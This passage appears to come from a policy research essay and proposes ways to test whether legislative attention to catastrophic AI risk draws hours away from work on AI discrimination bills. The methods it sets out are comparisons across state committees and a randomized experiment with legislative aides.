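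In the closest later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see what moves them to act. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, legislators who take up catastrophic risk are probably responding more to experts, donors or recent incidents than to frightened voters. That would make public opinion an even worse place to look for evidence that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms.

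A better test would take every state legislative committee that handled AI discrimination bills between 2021 and 2027, and compare those that also received a bill on catastrophic risk with those that did not. For each committee, researchers could record the hours it spent on the discrimination bills, the duties each draft gained or lost, and how each bill ended.

In a hypothetical example, committees that received a catastrophic-risk bill increase their hearings on discrimination from 10 hours to 14, while other committees increase theirs from 10 to 18. Both groups spend more time on discrimination, but the bill appears to have made the increase four hours smaller. If the first group had reached 20 hours instead, the bill would appear to have added to the time spent on discrimination.

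The main difficulty is that legislatures don't take up catastrophic risk at random. California was already considering many kinds of AI legislation, and including such states could make attention to catastrophic risk and attention to present harms look more compatible than they are. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing committees within one state, since a labour committee may handle a bill on hiring software but never see one on frontier models. They would also need to interview the bills' drafters, because a duty can disappear from a bill for reasons that no transcript records.

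An experiment with legislative aides would avoid the problem of selection. Half the aides, chosen at random, would read a briefing on catastrophic risk, and the other half would read one of the same length on an unrelated subject. Each aide would then divide 20 hours of hearings among catastrophic risk, discrimination by AI, other AI bills, and subjects outside AI, such as housing and roads. Because the total is fixed, the aides would have to trade one subject against another, which the Zurich participants never had to do. The results would show whether aides took the hours for catastrophic risk from discrimination or from subjects outside AI.
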